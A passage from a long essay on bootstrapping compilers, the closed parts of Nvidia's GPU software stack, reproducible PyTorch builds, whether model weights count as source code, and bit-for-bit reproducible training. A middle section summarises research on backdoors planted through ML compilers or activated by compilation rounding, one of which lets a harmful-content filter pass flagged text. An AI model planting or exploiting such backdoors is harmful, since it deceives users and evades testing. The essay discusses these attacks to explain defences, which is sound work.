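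Wurmus tried to bootstrap GHC using Hugs, a Haskell interpreter written in C. *Bootstrapping Haskell* (2017), his account of the attempt, explains that Hugs can't handle circular dependencies between modules, which even the earliest versions of GHC contain. He therefore used Hugs to run nhc98, a simpler compiler that was last released in 2010 and works only on 32-bit machines. nhc98 produced C code, but the resulting programs crashed. Even a working nhc98 would lack many features that GHC's current source uses.

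Camlboot's main shortcut, ignoring types, wouldn't work for Haskell either. Haskell's type classes let the type of an expression determine which code runs, so an interpreter that ignored types often couldn't select the right code.

People used to move GHC to a new system by compiling C files from an existing GHC. According to a conversation in NetBSD's *porting and updating ghc*, this is no longer supported. That method would only have hidden the need for an existing GHC, since one had to generate the files.

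Breitner (2023), in *More thoughts on a bootstrappable GHC*, considers Wurmus's attempt the most promising so far. Breitner proposes simplifying GHC's source until Hugs or nhc98 can handle it. This would mean removing everything that GHC doesn't need to compile itself, merging the circular modules by hand and replacing the more advanced types with ordinary ones. Other people have suggested MicroHs, a small Haskell compiler that can be built with a C compiler but also needs a generated file that comes with it.

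### Generated files published as source

A generated file of this kind can reintroduce the same circular dependency on a smaller scale. It is often plain text, so it looks like source code, but regenerating it may require the program that wrote it, as live-bootstrap's developers found with bison's parser.

Parsers are a typical case. A generator turns a programmer's short grammar into long tables of numbers that are hard to read. Similarly, autoconf generates configure scripts, which adapt a build to the user's machine, turning a short description into thousands of lines. A reviewer may read the short original while the build uses the long published copy, which might not match it. In the xz backdoor of 2024, the code that started the attack was in the build files of the published archive but not in the public repository.

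OCaml's ocamllex generates lexers, programs that split text into words and symbols. It contains a lexer that it generated itself, so building it requires a copy of ocamllex. Courant and colleagues wrote a replacement lexer by hand, used it to build a first ocamllex, and used that ocamllex to generate the proper lexer. A participant in the OCaml discussion objected that Camlboot contained a generated lexer whose tables nobody could review. Another replied that this file was in an outdated copy of the project, not the main one. However, they did find a bytecode file in the main copy whose purpose was unclear.

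Courant and colleagues loosely define source code as documents designed for human understanding, but concede that the line between source code and generated files is "very blurry".

### What people needed to regain the path

In all of these cases people still had the current compiler's source and knew the language well, but they had lost a way of building it without an existing binary. The paths for Go and Java exist because someone kept old versions, including, for Java, the particular ones that work together. The source alone is not always enough, as the old versions of rustc show. GNU Guix reports that the GNU project was already doing much of this work in the early 1990s, and that people trying to repeat it found that much of the practice had been forgotten. GNU's developers have since made some of the work harder, for example by making their C library require Python in 2018.

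Written specifications were of limited help. nhc98 supports the Haskell 98 standard, but GHC's source uses features outside it. OCaml's developers had introduced one feature, an option for giving modules shorter names, by describing how the compiler should handle it. When Courant and colleagues tried to define what a program using it should do, their first definition was wrong for some programs. They recommend that language designers maintain a simple reference interpreter so that they notice such gaps when they change the language.

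Some of the knowledge was not in any document. Some months earlier, the contributor who discussed GHC 0.29 had emailed Lennart Augustsson, the developer of another old Haskell compiler, and never heard back.

The successful projects could also check their work in ways that would be impossible if no working compiler had survived. Courant and colleagues tested interp by compiling it with the existing OCaml compiler, and they could compare their final files with the official ones.

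## The closed parts of the GPU software stack

Rust, OCaml, Java and Haskell are hard to bootstrap, but their compilers' source code is public. On Nvidia's GPUs, the most widely used for training models, several programs between the framework and the chip are available only as binaries. Reviving old versions or writing a substitute interpreter doesn't help when the source code isn't available.

A single matrix multiplication passes through most of these programs. A matrix is a table of numbers. Multiplying one with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by one with the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) gives the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Each number in the result is a sum of products, such as 19 = 1 × 5 + 2 × 7. Training consists largely of multiplying matrices with thousands of rows and columns. A PyTorch programmer requests a multiplication by writing `torch.matmul(a, b)`.

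### From PyTorch to the chip

| Layer | Part in the multiplication | Source | Can outsiders rebuild it? | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Selects a routine for the device and the type of number | Public | Yes | Whoever packages it |
| cuBLAS | Supplies ready-made GPU code for multiplying matrices | Closed | No | Nvidia, or a distribution that repackages it |
| ptxas, an assembler | Translates routines that don't come ready-made | Closed | No | Nvidia, or a distribution that repackages it |
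| User-space driver | Puts the routine and the location of the data in a queue for the GPU | Closed | No | Nvidia, or a distribution that repackages it |
| Kernel module | Gives the program access to the GPU and its memory | Public | Yes | Whoever builds it |
| GPU firmware | Manages the GPU from a small processor on the chip | Closed | No | Nvidia |

cuBLAS contains machine code for many matrix sizes and several generations of chip. cuDNN, which is also closed, does the same for other operations in neural networks. Both are binary seeds that take up hundreds of megabytes, and matching checksums can't show what is in them.

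A plain call to `torch.matmul` doesn't need ptxas on the user's machine, because it uses cuBLAS routines that Nvidia has already translated into machine code. But PyTorch also has its own compiler, which generates new GPU routines to suit a particular model. ptxas takes these routines in PTX, an assembly language that Nvidia documents publicly, and translates them into machine code for one generation of chip. Thompson's warning about tampered assemblers applies to ptxas, and testers can't include it in diverse double-compiling without its source.

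The kernel module is the exception, because Nvidia publishes its source with every release under two free licences, MIT and GPLv2, according to the README for its Linux driver. GPUs from the Blackwell generation onwards work only with this open version. Users can compile it themselves, but the README's instructions are to install everything else first from Nvidia's ready-made package, which must be the same version as the module. When Nvidia announced the open module, it said the module works with the same firmware and user-space software as the closed one. *NVIDIA Surprises with Open Source GPU Kernel Modules*, a news report from the time, noted that the user-space drivers would stay proprietary "for now, at least".

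Nvidia also produces the published code by processing a code base that its open and closed drivers share, as it explains in an older README, for version 530.41.03. This isn't suspicious, but a project as strict as live-bootstrap would want the original code. In the same README, Nvidia allows almost any recent version of GCC or Clang, so anyone who wants to check its precompiled module has to find out exactly which one it used.

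The small processor in the last row of the table is called the GSP. According to *GSP Firmware*, a chapter of Nvidia's driver documentation, the GSP's firmware does tasks that the driver traditionally did on the CPU. Nvidia documents a setting that turns the GSP off, but the open kernel module doesn't work without it. Owners of some older GPUs can therefore avoid this firmware only by using the closed module, and owners of Blackwell GPUs can't avoid it at all.

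Nvidia signs the firmware, and the GPU checks the signature before running the firmware. This stops an outsider from substituting a malicious version. It also means that even if Nvidia published the source, users could run only builds identical to Nvidia's own.

### AMD, Google and the open drivers

AMD's equivalent of CUDA is ROCm, which AMD describes as a free and open-source software ecosystem. The source code is public for its matrix library (rocBLAS), its compiler, and the user-space software that sends work to the GPU. AMD's kernel driver is part of Linux. An outsider can therefore rebuild nearly all the software that a matrix multiplication passes through, but not the firmware, which AMD distributes as binaries.

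Google's TPU, a machine learning chip, is closed at a higher level of the software stack. Much of its compiler, XLA, is open source, but programs reach the chip through libtpu, a library that Google supplies only as a binary. Most users also rent TPUs from Google, so they can't choose the firmware or inspect the machine.

Several projects are replacing parts of the software for Nvidia's GPUs:

| Project | What it replaces | What it still needs |
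|---|---|---|
| Nouveau, a kernel driver in Linux | Nvidia's kernel module | Nvidia's firmware |
| Nova, a newer kernel driver in development | Nvidia's kernel module | Nvidia's firmware |
| NVK, part of the Mesa graphics project | The user-space driver and ptxas | Nvidia's firmware, and programs written for Vulkan instead of CUDA |
| tinygrad, a small framework with its own drivers | cuBLAS, cuDNN and the user-space driver | Nvidia's firmware and usually an Nvidia compiler |

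None of them removes the firmware. The Linux kernel documentation's *drm/nouveau NVIDIA GPU Driver* describes the queues Nouveau uses to exchange messages with the GSP, and points to Nvidia's published code for their format. tinygrad can also replace AMD's kernel driver on some GPUs, but it still loads AMD's firmware.

NVK is the most interesting of these for bootstrapping, because its developers wrote a compiler for Nvidia's chips that doesn't use ptxas. But NVK supports Vulkan, a different programming interface, so it can't run cuBLAS. Someone would have to rewrite the matrix routines, and would probably struggle to match the speed of Nvidia's, which are tuned for each chip.

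### Building PyTorch from source

PyTorch itself is open source, but it isn't easy to build from source. Ludovic Courtès, the Guix developer who reviewed the path to Java, tried to package it for Guix. The Linux news site LWN summarised two things that surprised him in *Courtès: What's in a package*. The first was that PyTorch, which people install as a Python package, is mainly a large C++ program. The second was that it included copies of the source code of 41 other projects, from small helper libraries to large neural network code. Each copy was another version for someone to review, and a security fix in the original project wouldn't automatically reach it.

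David Elsing later separated the many remaining copies so that Guix could build each project on its own. According to a note on Guix's *python-pytorch* page, which offers version 2.0.1, the standard package "does not provide GPU support".

AMD's open-source code lets packagers build more of the GPU stack from source. In *HIP and AMD come to ROCm*, Courtès (2024) announced that AMD engineers had contributed more than 100 packages to Guix-HPC, a collection for scientific computing. Two months later, in *PyTorch with ROCm*, Elsing (2024) reported that he had used them to build PyTorch 2.2.1. It seemed to work fine on his own GPU, the only type he had tested, but he had not applied his usual quality standard. In a message quoted in Courtès's reply, Elsing added that some ROCm packages needed a great deal of time and memory to build, even for a single type of GPU. Courtès offered to include the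 work in Guix-HPC, and Elsing agreed on the GNU mailing list that the ROCm packages weren't ready for Guix itself.

Even so, this is probably close to a GPU toolchain that people could build from a readable seed. Guix's compilers trace back to the 357-byte program, so a finished version would extend that chain of builds to a working GPU. Its users would still have to trust AMD's firmware, along with the kernel and the Guile binary that Guix already relies on.

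Debian keeps the CPU, CUDA and ROCm versions of PyTorch in one source tree, each with its own control file, but the three have fared very differently.

The CPU version of PyTorch, the framework underneath much of machine learning, is in Debian's main collection, which accepts only free software that needs nothing from outside it. Debian's *pytorch* page for November 2026 lists version 2.14.1 for five types of processor, with 23 Debian patches. According to the page, the package has failed to build during reproducibility testing since 28 October. If the build didn't finish, there was no second file to compare, so the test currently provides no evidence about whether the published package matches its source. The page also lists bugs in eight other packages that could cause PyTorch to be automatically removed from the next release, a sign of how many programs it depends on.

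The CUDA version of PyTorch is in "contrib", Debian's collection for free software that depends on software outside main. Its build dependencies include Nvidia's CUDA toolkit and cuDNN. Debian's *pytorch-cuda* page shows that the package was at version 2.6.0 in early 2026, when PyTorch had reached 2.10.0, and that Debian had removed it from testing in November 2025. The page records that a developer uploaded the binaries for Intel and AMD processors along with the source, and the Debian changelog mentions a "manual rebuild". Users of those binaries therefore apparently have to trust the developer's computer as well as Nvidia. A rebuilder who reproduced the package byte for byte would have checked PyTorch's code, but not the closed libraries it calls to multiply matrices.

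ROCm has taken longer but made more progress. In March 2025, a contributor to a Debian mailing list tried to build PyTorch with Debian's own ROCm packages. Two of the supporting libraries compiled, but ATen, which contains tensor operations such as matrix multiplication, needed more work. By February 2026, Ubuntu, which is based on Debian, had accepted a ROCm version of PyTorch 2.9.1. Limonciello (2026) signed the upload from an AMD address. Arch Linux has its own package, *python-pytorch-rocm 2.12.1-2* (2026), built in June.

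Training large models takes more than a ROCm build of PyTorch. LLNL, a US government laboratory, warns in its guide for supercomputer users that they generally also need matching versions of ROCm, a supported compiler and the software through which many machines work together.

### When compiling a model changes it

Once a model works in PyTorch, its developers often run it through a machine learning compiler, which merges operations and generates code for a particular chip. They mostly test the model before this step and assume that compiling it changes only its speed.

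In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) altered TVM, a widely used open-source compiler, so that it added a backdoor to the models it compiled. The backdoor worked every time its trigger was present and had no effect on ordinary inputs. In one demonstration, a filter correctly flagged a passage about torture as harmful, but accepted it once the trigger was added. The text trigger didn't occur anywhere in Wikipedia, so testers would be very unlikely to find it by chance. Inspecting the training data, the weights or the design of the model wouldn't reveal the backdoor either, because it is in none of them.

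*ML models must also think about trusting trust*, a post by the researchers on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, connects this to Thompson's lecture. The comparison is apt, although their compiler doesn't need to copy itself into later compilers. Clifford and colleagues describe three ways the attack could reach users: a user downloads a model that is already compiled, a user installs a compiler binary without checking it, or an attacker contributes malicious code that the compiler's developers accept. Rebuilding the compiler from source would remove tampering that is only in a binary, but not tampering in accepted source code. If the compiler is closed, as ptxas is, outsiders can't tell these cases apart.

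More recent attacks work with a compiler that nobody has tampered with, and depend on how computers round numbers. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, because the format can't represent 16,777,217. Adding another 1 gives the same result. But if the computer adds the two 1s first, the total is 16,777,218, which the format can represent. Compilers reorder calculations to save time, which also changes the rounding.

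In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured this effect with three unmodified compilers, on a CPU and on an Nvidia GPU. Compiling always changed the models' numerical outputs, but never by more than about a millionth. For each combination, the decisions on 100 randomly chosen inputs were the same before and after compiling, so a developer could reasonably have concluded that the difference didn't matter.

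The researchers then prepared six models with a backdoor that compilation activated. Before compilation, the trigger had no effect and four backdoor detectors found nothing. After compilation, the trigger worked every time, while the models' decisions on ordinary inputs stayed the same. The researchers also looked for accidental cases among 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. In 31 of them, they found inputs on which compilation changed the model's decision. They had searched for inputs on which the model's two best answers were nearly tied, so the result doesn't show how often compilation changes decisions on ordinary inputs. But no one had planted these weaknesses, so they are strong evidence that matching decisions on a sample of inputs don't guarantee matching decisions on all inputs.

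Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations*, extended the attack to language models. They used four small open models, with up to about three billion weights, and four tasks, including answering medical questions and choosing actions for a robot. With PyTorch's standard compiler, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time on average, and between 70 and 100% in individual cases, without reducing accuracy on ordinary inputs. It was less well hidden than Chen and colleagues' attack, because even without compilation the models gave wrong answers to about 7% of inputs containing the trigger. These results don't establish that the attack would work equally well on frontier models, which are far larger.

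Rebuilding the compiler does not prevent this attack, because the attacker has changed only the weights. A team could build PyTorch's compiler from a seed of a few hundred bytes, read every line of its source and find nothing wrong. Anyone who compiles the same weights with that compiler will still reproduce the backdoor.

### Checking the results instead

People who can't rebuild a layer can still check what it computes. For example, they can repeat some of the calculations on a CPU, using a version of PyTorch built entirely from source. This check relies on the CPU but not on Nvidia's libraries or firmware.

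A CPU is much slower, but it can check the GPU's result without repeating the whole multiplication. Suppose the GPU has multiplied A by B and returned C. The checker chooses a random column of numbers, x, multiplies B by x and then A by the result, and compares this with C times x. In the example at the start of this section, let x be (1, −1). B times x is (−1, −1), and A times that is (−3, −7). C times x is (19 − 22, 43 − 50), which is also (−3, −7). If the GPU had returned 51 instead of 50, C times x would have been (−3, −8), which doesn't match.

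For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, a full multiplication takes about 69 billion products, and this check takes about 50 million. If each number in x is 1 or −1 at random, a wrong C passes at most half the time, so its chance of passing twenty independent checks is less than one in a million. The checker must choose x only after receiving C, because a tampered GPU that had x in advance could return a wrong C that passes.

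Those odds assume exact arithmetic, but the CPU and the GPU round differently. The checker therefore has to accept small differences, and tampering that stays within them will pass. The attacks by Chen and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues rely on differences this small. Comparing the model's final answers with those of an uncompiled copy is more useful against such attacks. Wang and colleagues similarly recommend keeping the configuration that passed the tests as a reference and looking for large differences when the optimised model runs.

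This works only for the inputs that someone compares, and comparing them all would take more computing time than compiling had saved. If a checker compares 1% at random, an attacker who uses the trigger once has a 99% chance of escaping notice. Sampling works better against tampering that affects many steps of a training run. With 100 altered steps, the chance of missing them all is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, and with 1,000 it is about 0.004%.

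Another option is to run the same model on GPUs from different manufacturers. As with the second compiler in Wheeler's test, an attacker who had tampered with cuBLAS or Nvidia's firmware would have to tamper with AMD's software in a matching way to avoid detection. However, Debian's *PyTorch compatibility*, a copy of AMD's documentation, says that PyTorch generates its source code for AMD's GPUs from its CUDA code, so a fault or backdoor in the CUDA code could affect results on both manufacturers' GPUs. The manufacturers' own libraries, drivers and firmware are separate, and these are the parts that outsiders most need to check.

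Comparing GPUs from two manufacturers also requires a tolerance, because their outputs can't be expected to match bit for bit. The comparison is a poor defence against an attack hidden in the weights. Chen and colleagues found that their attack carried over between compilers and hardware configurations. If that is also true between manufacturers, both GPUs could return the attacker's answer, and the tester would take their agreement as a good sign. An uncompiled copy of the model on either GPU would then be a better reference. A second manufacturer's GPU is more useful when the suspected component is a closed library.

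Both methods can only find tampering that changes the results. A driver or firmware that multiplied every matrix correctly and also copied the weights to someone else would pass every comparison.

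## Whether trained weights are source code or a binary

An attacker can hide a backdoor in a model's weights, which nobody can read. The remedy for a backdoored compiler is to review its source and rebuild it. With weights, people disagree about what the source is, and some argue that it is the weights themselves.

The dispute is about how to apply the definition of source code in the GNU General Public License (GPL), the best-known free software licence. The GPL defines it as the preferred form of a program for making modifications to it. Someone who wants to change how `gcc` behaves edits its C++ files, not its machine code, so the C++ files are the source. For an ordinary program, the form people prefer to edit is usually also readable and is what the compiler turns into the binary, but no single file meets all three conditions for a model.

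### Training as compilation

On a mailing list in December 2016, Richard Stallman, who founded the GNU project and the Free Software Foundation, compared the training program to a compiler, the training data to source code and the trained model to object code. In his view, someone who releases a model but keeps the modified training data private is releasing a compiled program without its source, which he considers unethical.

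Mo Zhou, a Debian developer, made the same comparison in 2025, when he proposed that Debian's developers vote on the question. In his published rationale, he wrote that `gcc` turns the text editor Emacs's source file into a program much as training software turns data into weights. He also listed changes that people can't properly make with the weights alone. Supporting a new language, for example, may require a new tokenizer, the program that cuts text into units. Cleanly removing the influence of particular documents from the weights is also hard, but someone who has the data can delete documents that shouldn't have been included and train again.

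The comparison is weaker when it comes to reading. A programmer can often predict what a line of C will do, but nobody can look at one document among billions and say how it will change the weights. OpenForum Europe, a think tank that supports the Open Source Initiative's approach, argues in its *OFE statement on the release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0* that models have no human-written form. A participant in the forum discussion *Training data access* went further and denied that a model is analogous to a binary, because its mathematical operations are exactly defined whether or not anyone knows the training data. But the operations in machine code are also exactly defined, and a disassembler can show what each instruction does without showing why the programmer wanted it.

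### Fine-tuning as editing

The case for calling weights source code is that people usually change a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new examples. One common method, LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and trains an addition to them. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, or about 16.8 million weights, the developer trains two narrow matrices, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096. Their product is the same size as the original matrix, so the developer can add it to the original. This takes only 65,536 new numbers, about 0.4% as many as in the original matrix, and none of the original training data. Most developers, including the ones who made the model, would choose fine-tuning over repeating the whole training run.

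Sam Hartman, another Debian developer, argued on these grounds that a model is often the preferred form for creating derived works. He also feared that insisting on training data would help large companies and push individuals out of free software. Zhou replied that derived works are only part of what software freedom covers, and that people should also be able to inspect, study and reproduce the original model. He compared models without data to firmware, which free software developers can distribute but can't really maintain.

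Zhou has the better argument. Editing a single byte in a hex editor may be the fastest way to change the 42 program's result, but that doesn't make the binary source code. A May 2025 message to Debian's developers similarly argued that weights are enough for some modifications but not all. Its writer also expects source code to reveal how people constructed the software. If a company had trained a model to praise its own products, someone with the training data might find the documents responsible. Without the data, they would have to detect the bias by reverse engineering, which would be much harder.

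Anyone who has a base model and the data for fine-tuning it can repeat the fine-tuning, but has to take the base model as given, so its weights are a binary seed for the rebuild. If the model has 70 billion weights of two bytes each, that seed is 140 gigabytes, compared with 357 bytes for Guix's.

### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. It doesn't accept weights alone as source code. Under the definition, the preferred form for modifying a machine learning system must include three elements:

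| Element | What the developer has to provide |
|---|---|
| Data information | Enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system" |
| Code | The complete source code for training and running the system, including how the developer processed and filtered the data |
| Parameters | The weights and other settings |

The data information must describe all the training data, including any that the developer can't share, and explain where it came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list all training data that is public or available from third parties, even for a fee, and where to get it. But the developer doesn't have to publish the data itself.

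The OSI's main reason, given in the answers that accompany *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, is that researchers and practitioners don't necessarily use the training data when they modify a model, though the data is important for studying it. The OSI says it reached its list by asking developers and researchers how they would fix a faulty AI system. Hatta explains a further, legal reason, which is that many collections of training data contain personal information or copyrighted works, or come from countries that let developers copy texts for analysis but not share them.

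Hatta describes the definition as requiring enough information to build an equivalent system with "the same or similar data". That phrase comes from draft version 0.0.8 and isn't in the final text, which doesn't specify what data the skilled person would use or how to measure whether two systems are substantially equivalent.

This makes the data information a poor basis for checking a published model. Suppose a developer trains on ten million documents, a thousand of which plant a backdoor, and leaves those thousand out of the description. A skilled person collects similar documents and trains a model that works just as well. Its weights differ from the published ones, but they would have differed even if the description had been complete, so the mismatch is not evidence that anything was left out. Diverse double-compiling worked for Wheeler because he had the exact source code. Zhou makes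 the same distinction in the rationale, calling a model trained on substitute data a mimic of the original and not a reproduction.

The OSI's website still showed version 1.0 in August 2026, but a stricter standard may be emerging elsewhere. According to a post by jomaris on a copy of Hacker News, G7 ministers approved shared terms for AI openness on 29 May 2026, after working with the OSI for three months. Under these terms, developers of "Open Source AI" could withhold training data only if publishing it was legally or technically impossible. The post is a second-hand account, and how strict the terms are would depend heavily on the exact wording of the exceptions.

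### Objections to the definition

Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects, objected within days. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”* (2024), he wrote that the definition fails to require that the public can reproduce the scientific process of building a system. He blamed the OSI's decision that at least one existing system had to be able to meet the definition. He wanted the OSI to reissue the text as recommendations, and announced that he would run for its board to make that happen.

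Kühn was less certain about what should replace it. He believed that public, freely licensed training data was the ideal form for modifying a model, but he didn't yet know whether it was the only acceptable one. He called a model philosophically much more complicated than a binary and its source, and expected a reasonable answer to take at least ten years.

The security expert Bruce Schneier was blunter, calling the definition "terrible" in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* because it allows secret training data and mechanisms. He is right about the data, since the definition lets a developer describe documents without publishing them, but he seems wrong about the mechanisms, because it requires the full training code and settings.

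The Free Software Foundation now reaches much the same conclusion as Stallman by a different argument. In slides it presented in 2025 at FOSDEM, a conference for open-source developers, the Foundation said that the parts of machine learning that aren't software have no equivalent of source code. But it also said that training data should be free, and that users need to be able to retrain a model from scratch as well as train it further. In April 2026, it listed complete training inputs, training settings, the trained model and the software's source code among the things users need, according to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses are Unethical and Nonfree*. The Foundation hasn't turned this into a full set of tests. Its Free Software Directory evaluates only the software in machine learning applications, according to the directory's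 *Machine Learning Team* page.

Calling weights object code doesn't settle how much data a developer must release. The consultancy inno3 calls them that in *An “AI Model Component” Note for Open Source Licenses*, a draft text that software authors could attach to an existing licence. But the June 2026 draft accepts a detailed description of the data in place of the data itself, much as the OSI does.

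### Debian's debate

Debian judges software for its main collection by the Debian Free Software Guidelines, which require source code. Zhou's proposal, published in Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), was that a model under a free licence doesn't meet the guidelines if its original training data or training program is missing. The discussion opened on 21 April 2025, and eight developers seconded the proposal. It would have kept such models out of the main collection, but didn't settle whether they could go into "non-free", a separate collection for software that doesn't meet the guidelines. According to Debian's background material, such models might satisfy the OSI's definition and still fail Zhou's test.

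The rule would also have affected software other than large language models. GNU Backgammon, a game that Debian has distributed for many years, uses a small neural network to judge positions. Stefano Zacchiroli looked into it and found that its training program was apparently available under the GPL. The training data was apparently available too, but without a declared licence. He thought copyright very likely didn't apply to the data.

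There was no vote. In early May, Zhou withdrew the proposal in a message titled *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025), because he thought developers weren't ready to decide and had had too little time to prepare alternatives. Hartman then formally withdrew his rival proposal, which hadn't found enough supporters (*Withdrawing my option*, 2025).

Zhou's message also described work he wanted to finish first. Nobody knew how many packages the rule would affect, so he outlined a program to search all of Debian's source packages. It would flag for human review any file in a format that often holds weights, any unknown binary, and any structured text file with more than a thousand numbers. As with generated parsers, the file type alone isn't enough to identify weights. He also planned to put a backdoor into a toy model on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap small computer, using only software and data that Debian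 already distributed. He would then ask anyone who considered weights the preferred form for modification to remove the backdoor by editing the numbers.

This is a good test of the claim, although it would need to allow fine-tuning as well as editing by hand. Someone might well train a known backdoor out of a small model without the original data. Showing that the model contains no other backdoor would be much harder.

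Debian's background material acknowledged that a strict definition of "free AI" may exclude every model that free software developers would find useful. They could write Emacs on their own and call it free, but they can't easily train a large model themselves.

Debian's developers voted in August 2026 on contributors' use of AI tools. The winning option in the *General Resolution* (2026), "Responsible Use of Generative AI", allows contributors to use these tools and makes them responsible for the results. It expects them to understand, review and test AI-assisted work before they submit it. It doesn't determine whether weights can enter the main collection without their training data.

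### What outsiders could rebuild from three releases

The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework sorts releases into three classes rather than giving a single verdict. It covers 17 components in all, and the OSI drew on it for a checklist that accompanied *Draft v.0.0.7 of the Open Source AI Definition is available for comments*. The lowest class, Class III (Open Model), requires the model's architecture, the final weights and some documentation, according to a participant in the discussion of *Draft v.0.0.9 of the Open Source AI Definition is available for comments*. Class II (Open Tooling) adds code such as the training program. Class I (Open Science) also requires the raw training data, intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) and log files.

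Developers differ in how much of their models they release. Meta released the weights of its Llama models but not their training data. The Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, publishes nearly everything about its OLMo models. Swiss universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre released Apertus in 2025, with scripts for assembling the training data from public sources.

| Release | What is public | What an outsider could rebuild |
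|---|---|---|
| Llama, open weights only | Weights and code for running the model | Fine-tuned versions, with Meta's weights as the seed |
| OLMo | Weights, training data, training code, checkpoints and logs | The whole process, starting from the published data |
| Apertus | Weights, training code, checkpoints and scripts for assembling the data | The whole process, if the sources are still available and unchanged |

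The condition for Apertus is serious, because web pages disappear at least as easily as the software libraries that old F-Droid apps needed.

Most people could not rebuild a model from even the most complete release. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion weights, and its developers trained it on about 15 trillion units of text. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per weight for each unit, which comes to about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A GPU that sustained 400 trillion operations a second would need about 500 years, and 4,000 of them would need about a month and a half. Checkpoints reduce the work, because a rebuilder can start from one and repeat only the training up to the next.

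Hatta points out that even a Class I release doesn't guarantee that a rebuilder will get identical weights. That also depends on whether the training run can be repeated exactly.

### Hatta's seven requirements

Hatta therefore proposes seven requirements for what he calls AGI-oriented reproducible builds. He uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean a system that can repeatedly improve or replicate itself. He intends the first five to apply to existing systems too, with increasing effort.

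| Requirement | What it demands | Hatta's category | In the 2024 definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1. Complete input enumeration | The exact training data, code, settings, starting weights or seed, toolchain and hardware | Engineering | Partly: code and settings, but only information about the data |
| R2. Deterministic training | The same inputs give the same weights, or weights within a stated tolerance | Engineering | No |
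| R3. Toolchain and hardware binding | Training tied to disclosed hardware, or software that removes the differences | Engineering | No |
| R4. Third-party attestation | Independent bodies repeat the training, or at least run the model, and publish checksums | Engineering | No |
| R5. Self-improvement log | A signed record of every change that the system makes to its own code, data or weights | Engineering | No |
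| R6. Recursive verifiability | Each such change leaves the system reproducible and open to audit | Research target | No |
| R7. Sustainable cost | Demands that people can afford to meet | Limit on feasibility | Not as a requirement |

R2 is less strict than its name suggests, because if exact repetition isn't feasible at large scale, the developer can instead state in advance how far the weights may differ and which statistical test will be used to check this. R4 corresponds to Debian's rebuilders, and Hatta suggests starting with small models, which ordinary research groups can afford to retrain.

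R6 would require modified versions of a reproducible system to be reproducible too. It is modelled on the GPL, which requires modified versions to stay under the same licence. Hatta admits that no proposed AI design clearly satisfies R6. Even R5, which he considers an engineering problem, would only record what an AI system changed. People would still have to read the changes, and a system that rewrote its training code every day could soon produce more than they could review.

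Hatta includes R7 to answer the objection that only the largest companies could afford to comply. He would adjust the requirements to a model's size and let outsiders repeat parts of the training rather than all of it. For AI systems in areas such as government procurement, defence and safety-critical medicine, he would require R1 to R4 from the start and phase in R5 and R6 later.

R1 conflicts most directly with the OSI's compromise because R1 requires the exact training data, which developers often can't lawfully redistribute. Developers could partly solve this by publishing a checksum for every document and the order in which the training program read the documents. An auditor with lawful access to the data could then confirm that the documents were the right ones and repeat part of the training. If a developer had left a thousand poisoned documents off the list, the auditor's result could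 differ from the developer's, provided that the training was repeatable and the auditor chose a part that used those documents. People without access to the data would have to rely on the auditor's report.

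## Re-running a training run bit for bit

If an auditor repeats part of a training run and gets different weights, this counts against the developer only if an honest repeat would have given identical weights. With ordinary software, developers can mostly get identical builds by removing dates, directory names and similar details. Training is harder to repeat because the same arithmetic can give different results on different machines.

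### Why the order of a sum matters

Compiling a model can change its outputs because reordering a sum changes the rounding, and training has the same problem. In the common 32-bit format, the only numbers available around 100,000,000 are multiples of 8. Two sums that are equal on paper therefore come out differently:

```
(100,000,000 - 100,000,000) + 1  =  1
100,000,000 + (-100,000,000 + 1)  =  0
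```

In the second line, the bracket should give −99,999,999. The computer rounds this to −100,000,000, and the 1 is lost.

Each entry in a large matrix product is a sum of thousands of terms. A GPU divides the terms among many small processing units and then combines their totals. Another type of GPU divides them differently, so its sums can differ by tiny amounts. Each training step starts from the weights the last one produced, so an early difference affects everything after it.

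PyTorch has a deterministic mode, which gives the same result each time on the same machine and configuration. According to Gensyn, a company that develops tools for checking AI computations, two generations of Nvidia GPU still give different outputs from each other in this mode. An outside auditor rarely has the developer's machines, so they need training to be cross-hardware reproducible, meaning that it produces the same bits on different kinds of processor.

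The order of sums is only one of the obstacles. In *Open-1B* (2026), Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues at Gensyn describe a training run that they designed for auditors to repeat on other hardware. They had to deal with these sources of difference:

| Source | How it changes the result | What Gensyn did |
|---|---|---|
| Order of sums | Each type of processor splits a long sum in its own way | Used one order everywhere |
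| Fused operations | Some instructions multiply and add with one rounding, others round twice | Always rounded twice |
| Subnormal numbers | Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, while Nvidia's keep them | Treated them as zero everywhere |
| Division | A CPU divides, while Nvidia's software may multiply by the reciprocal | Always multiplied by the reciprocal |
| Random numbers | Different generators turn the same seed into different numbers | Computed each number from the seed and its position |
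| Data order | The number of GPUs affects which texts the model sees together | Fixed one sequence of texts in advance |
| Communication | The software that adds up results from several GPUs chooses an order to suit the cluster | Wrote replacements with a fixed order |
| Choice of kernel | Software picks from several GPU routines, known as kernels, for the same operation | Sent every operation through one library |

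Suppose a computer that keeps three significant digits has to work out 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51. The exact product is 1.5129. If the computer rounds the product before subtracting, the answer is 0, but if it uses a fused operation, which rounds only at the end, the answer is 0.0029.

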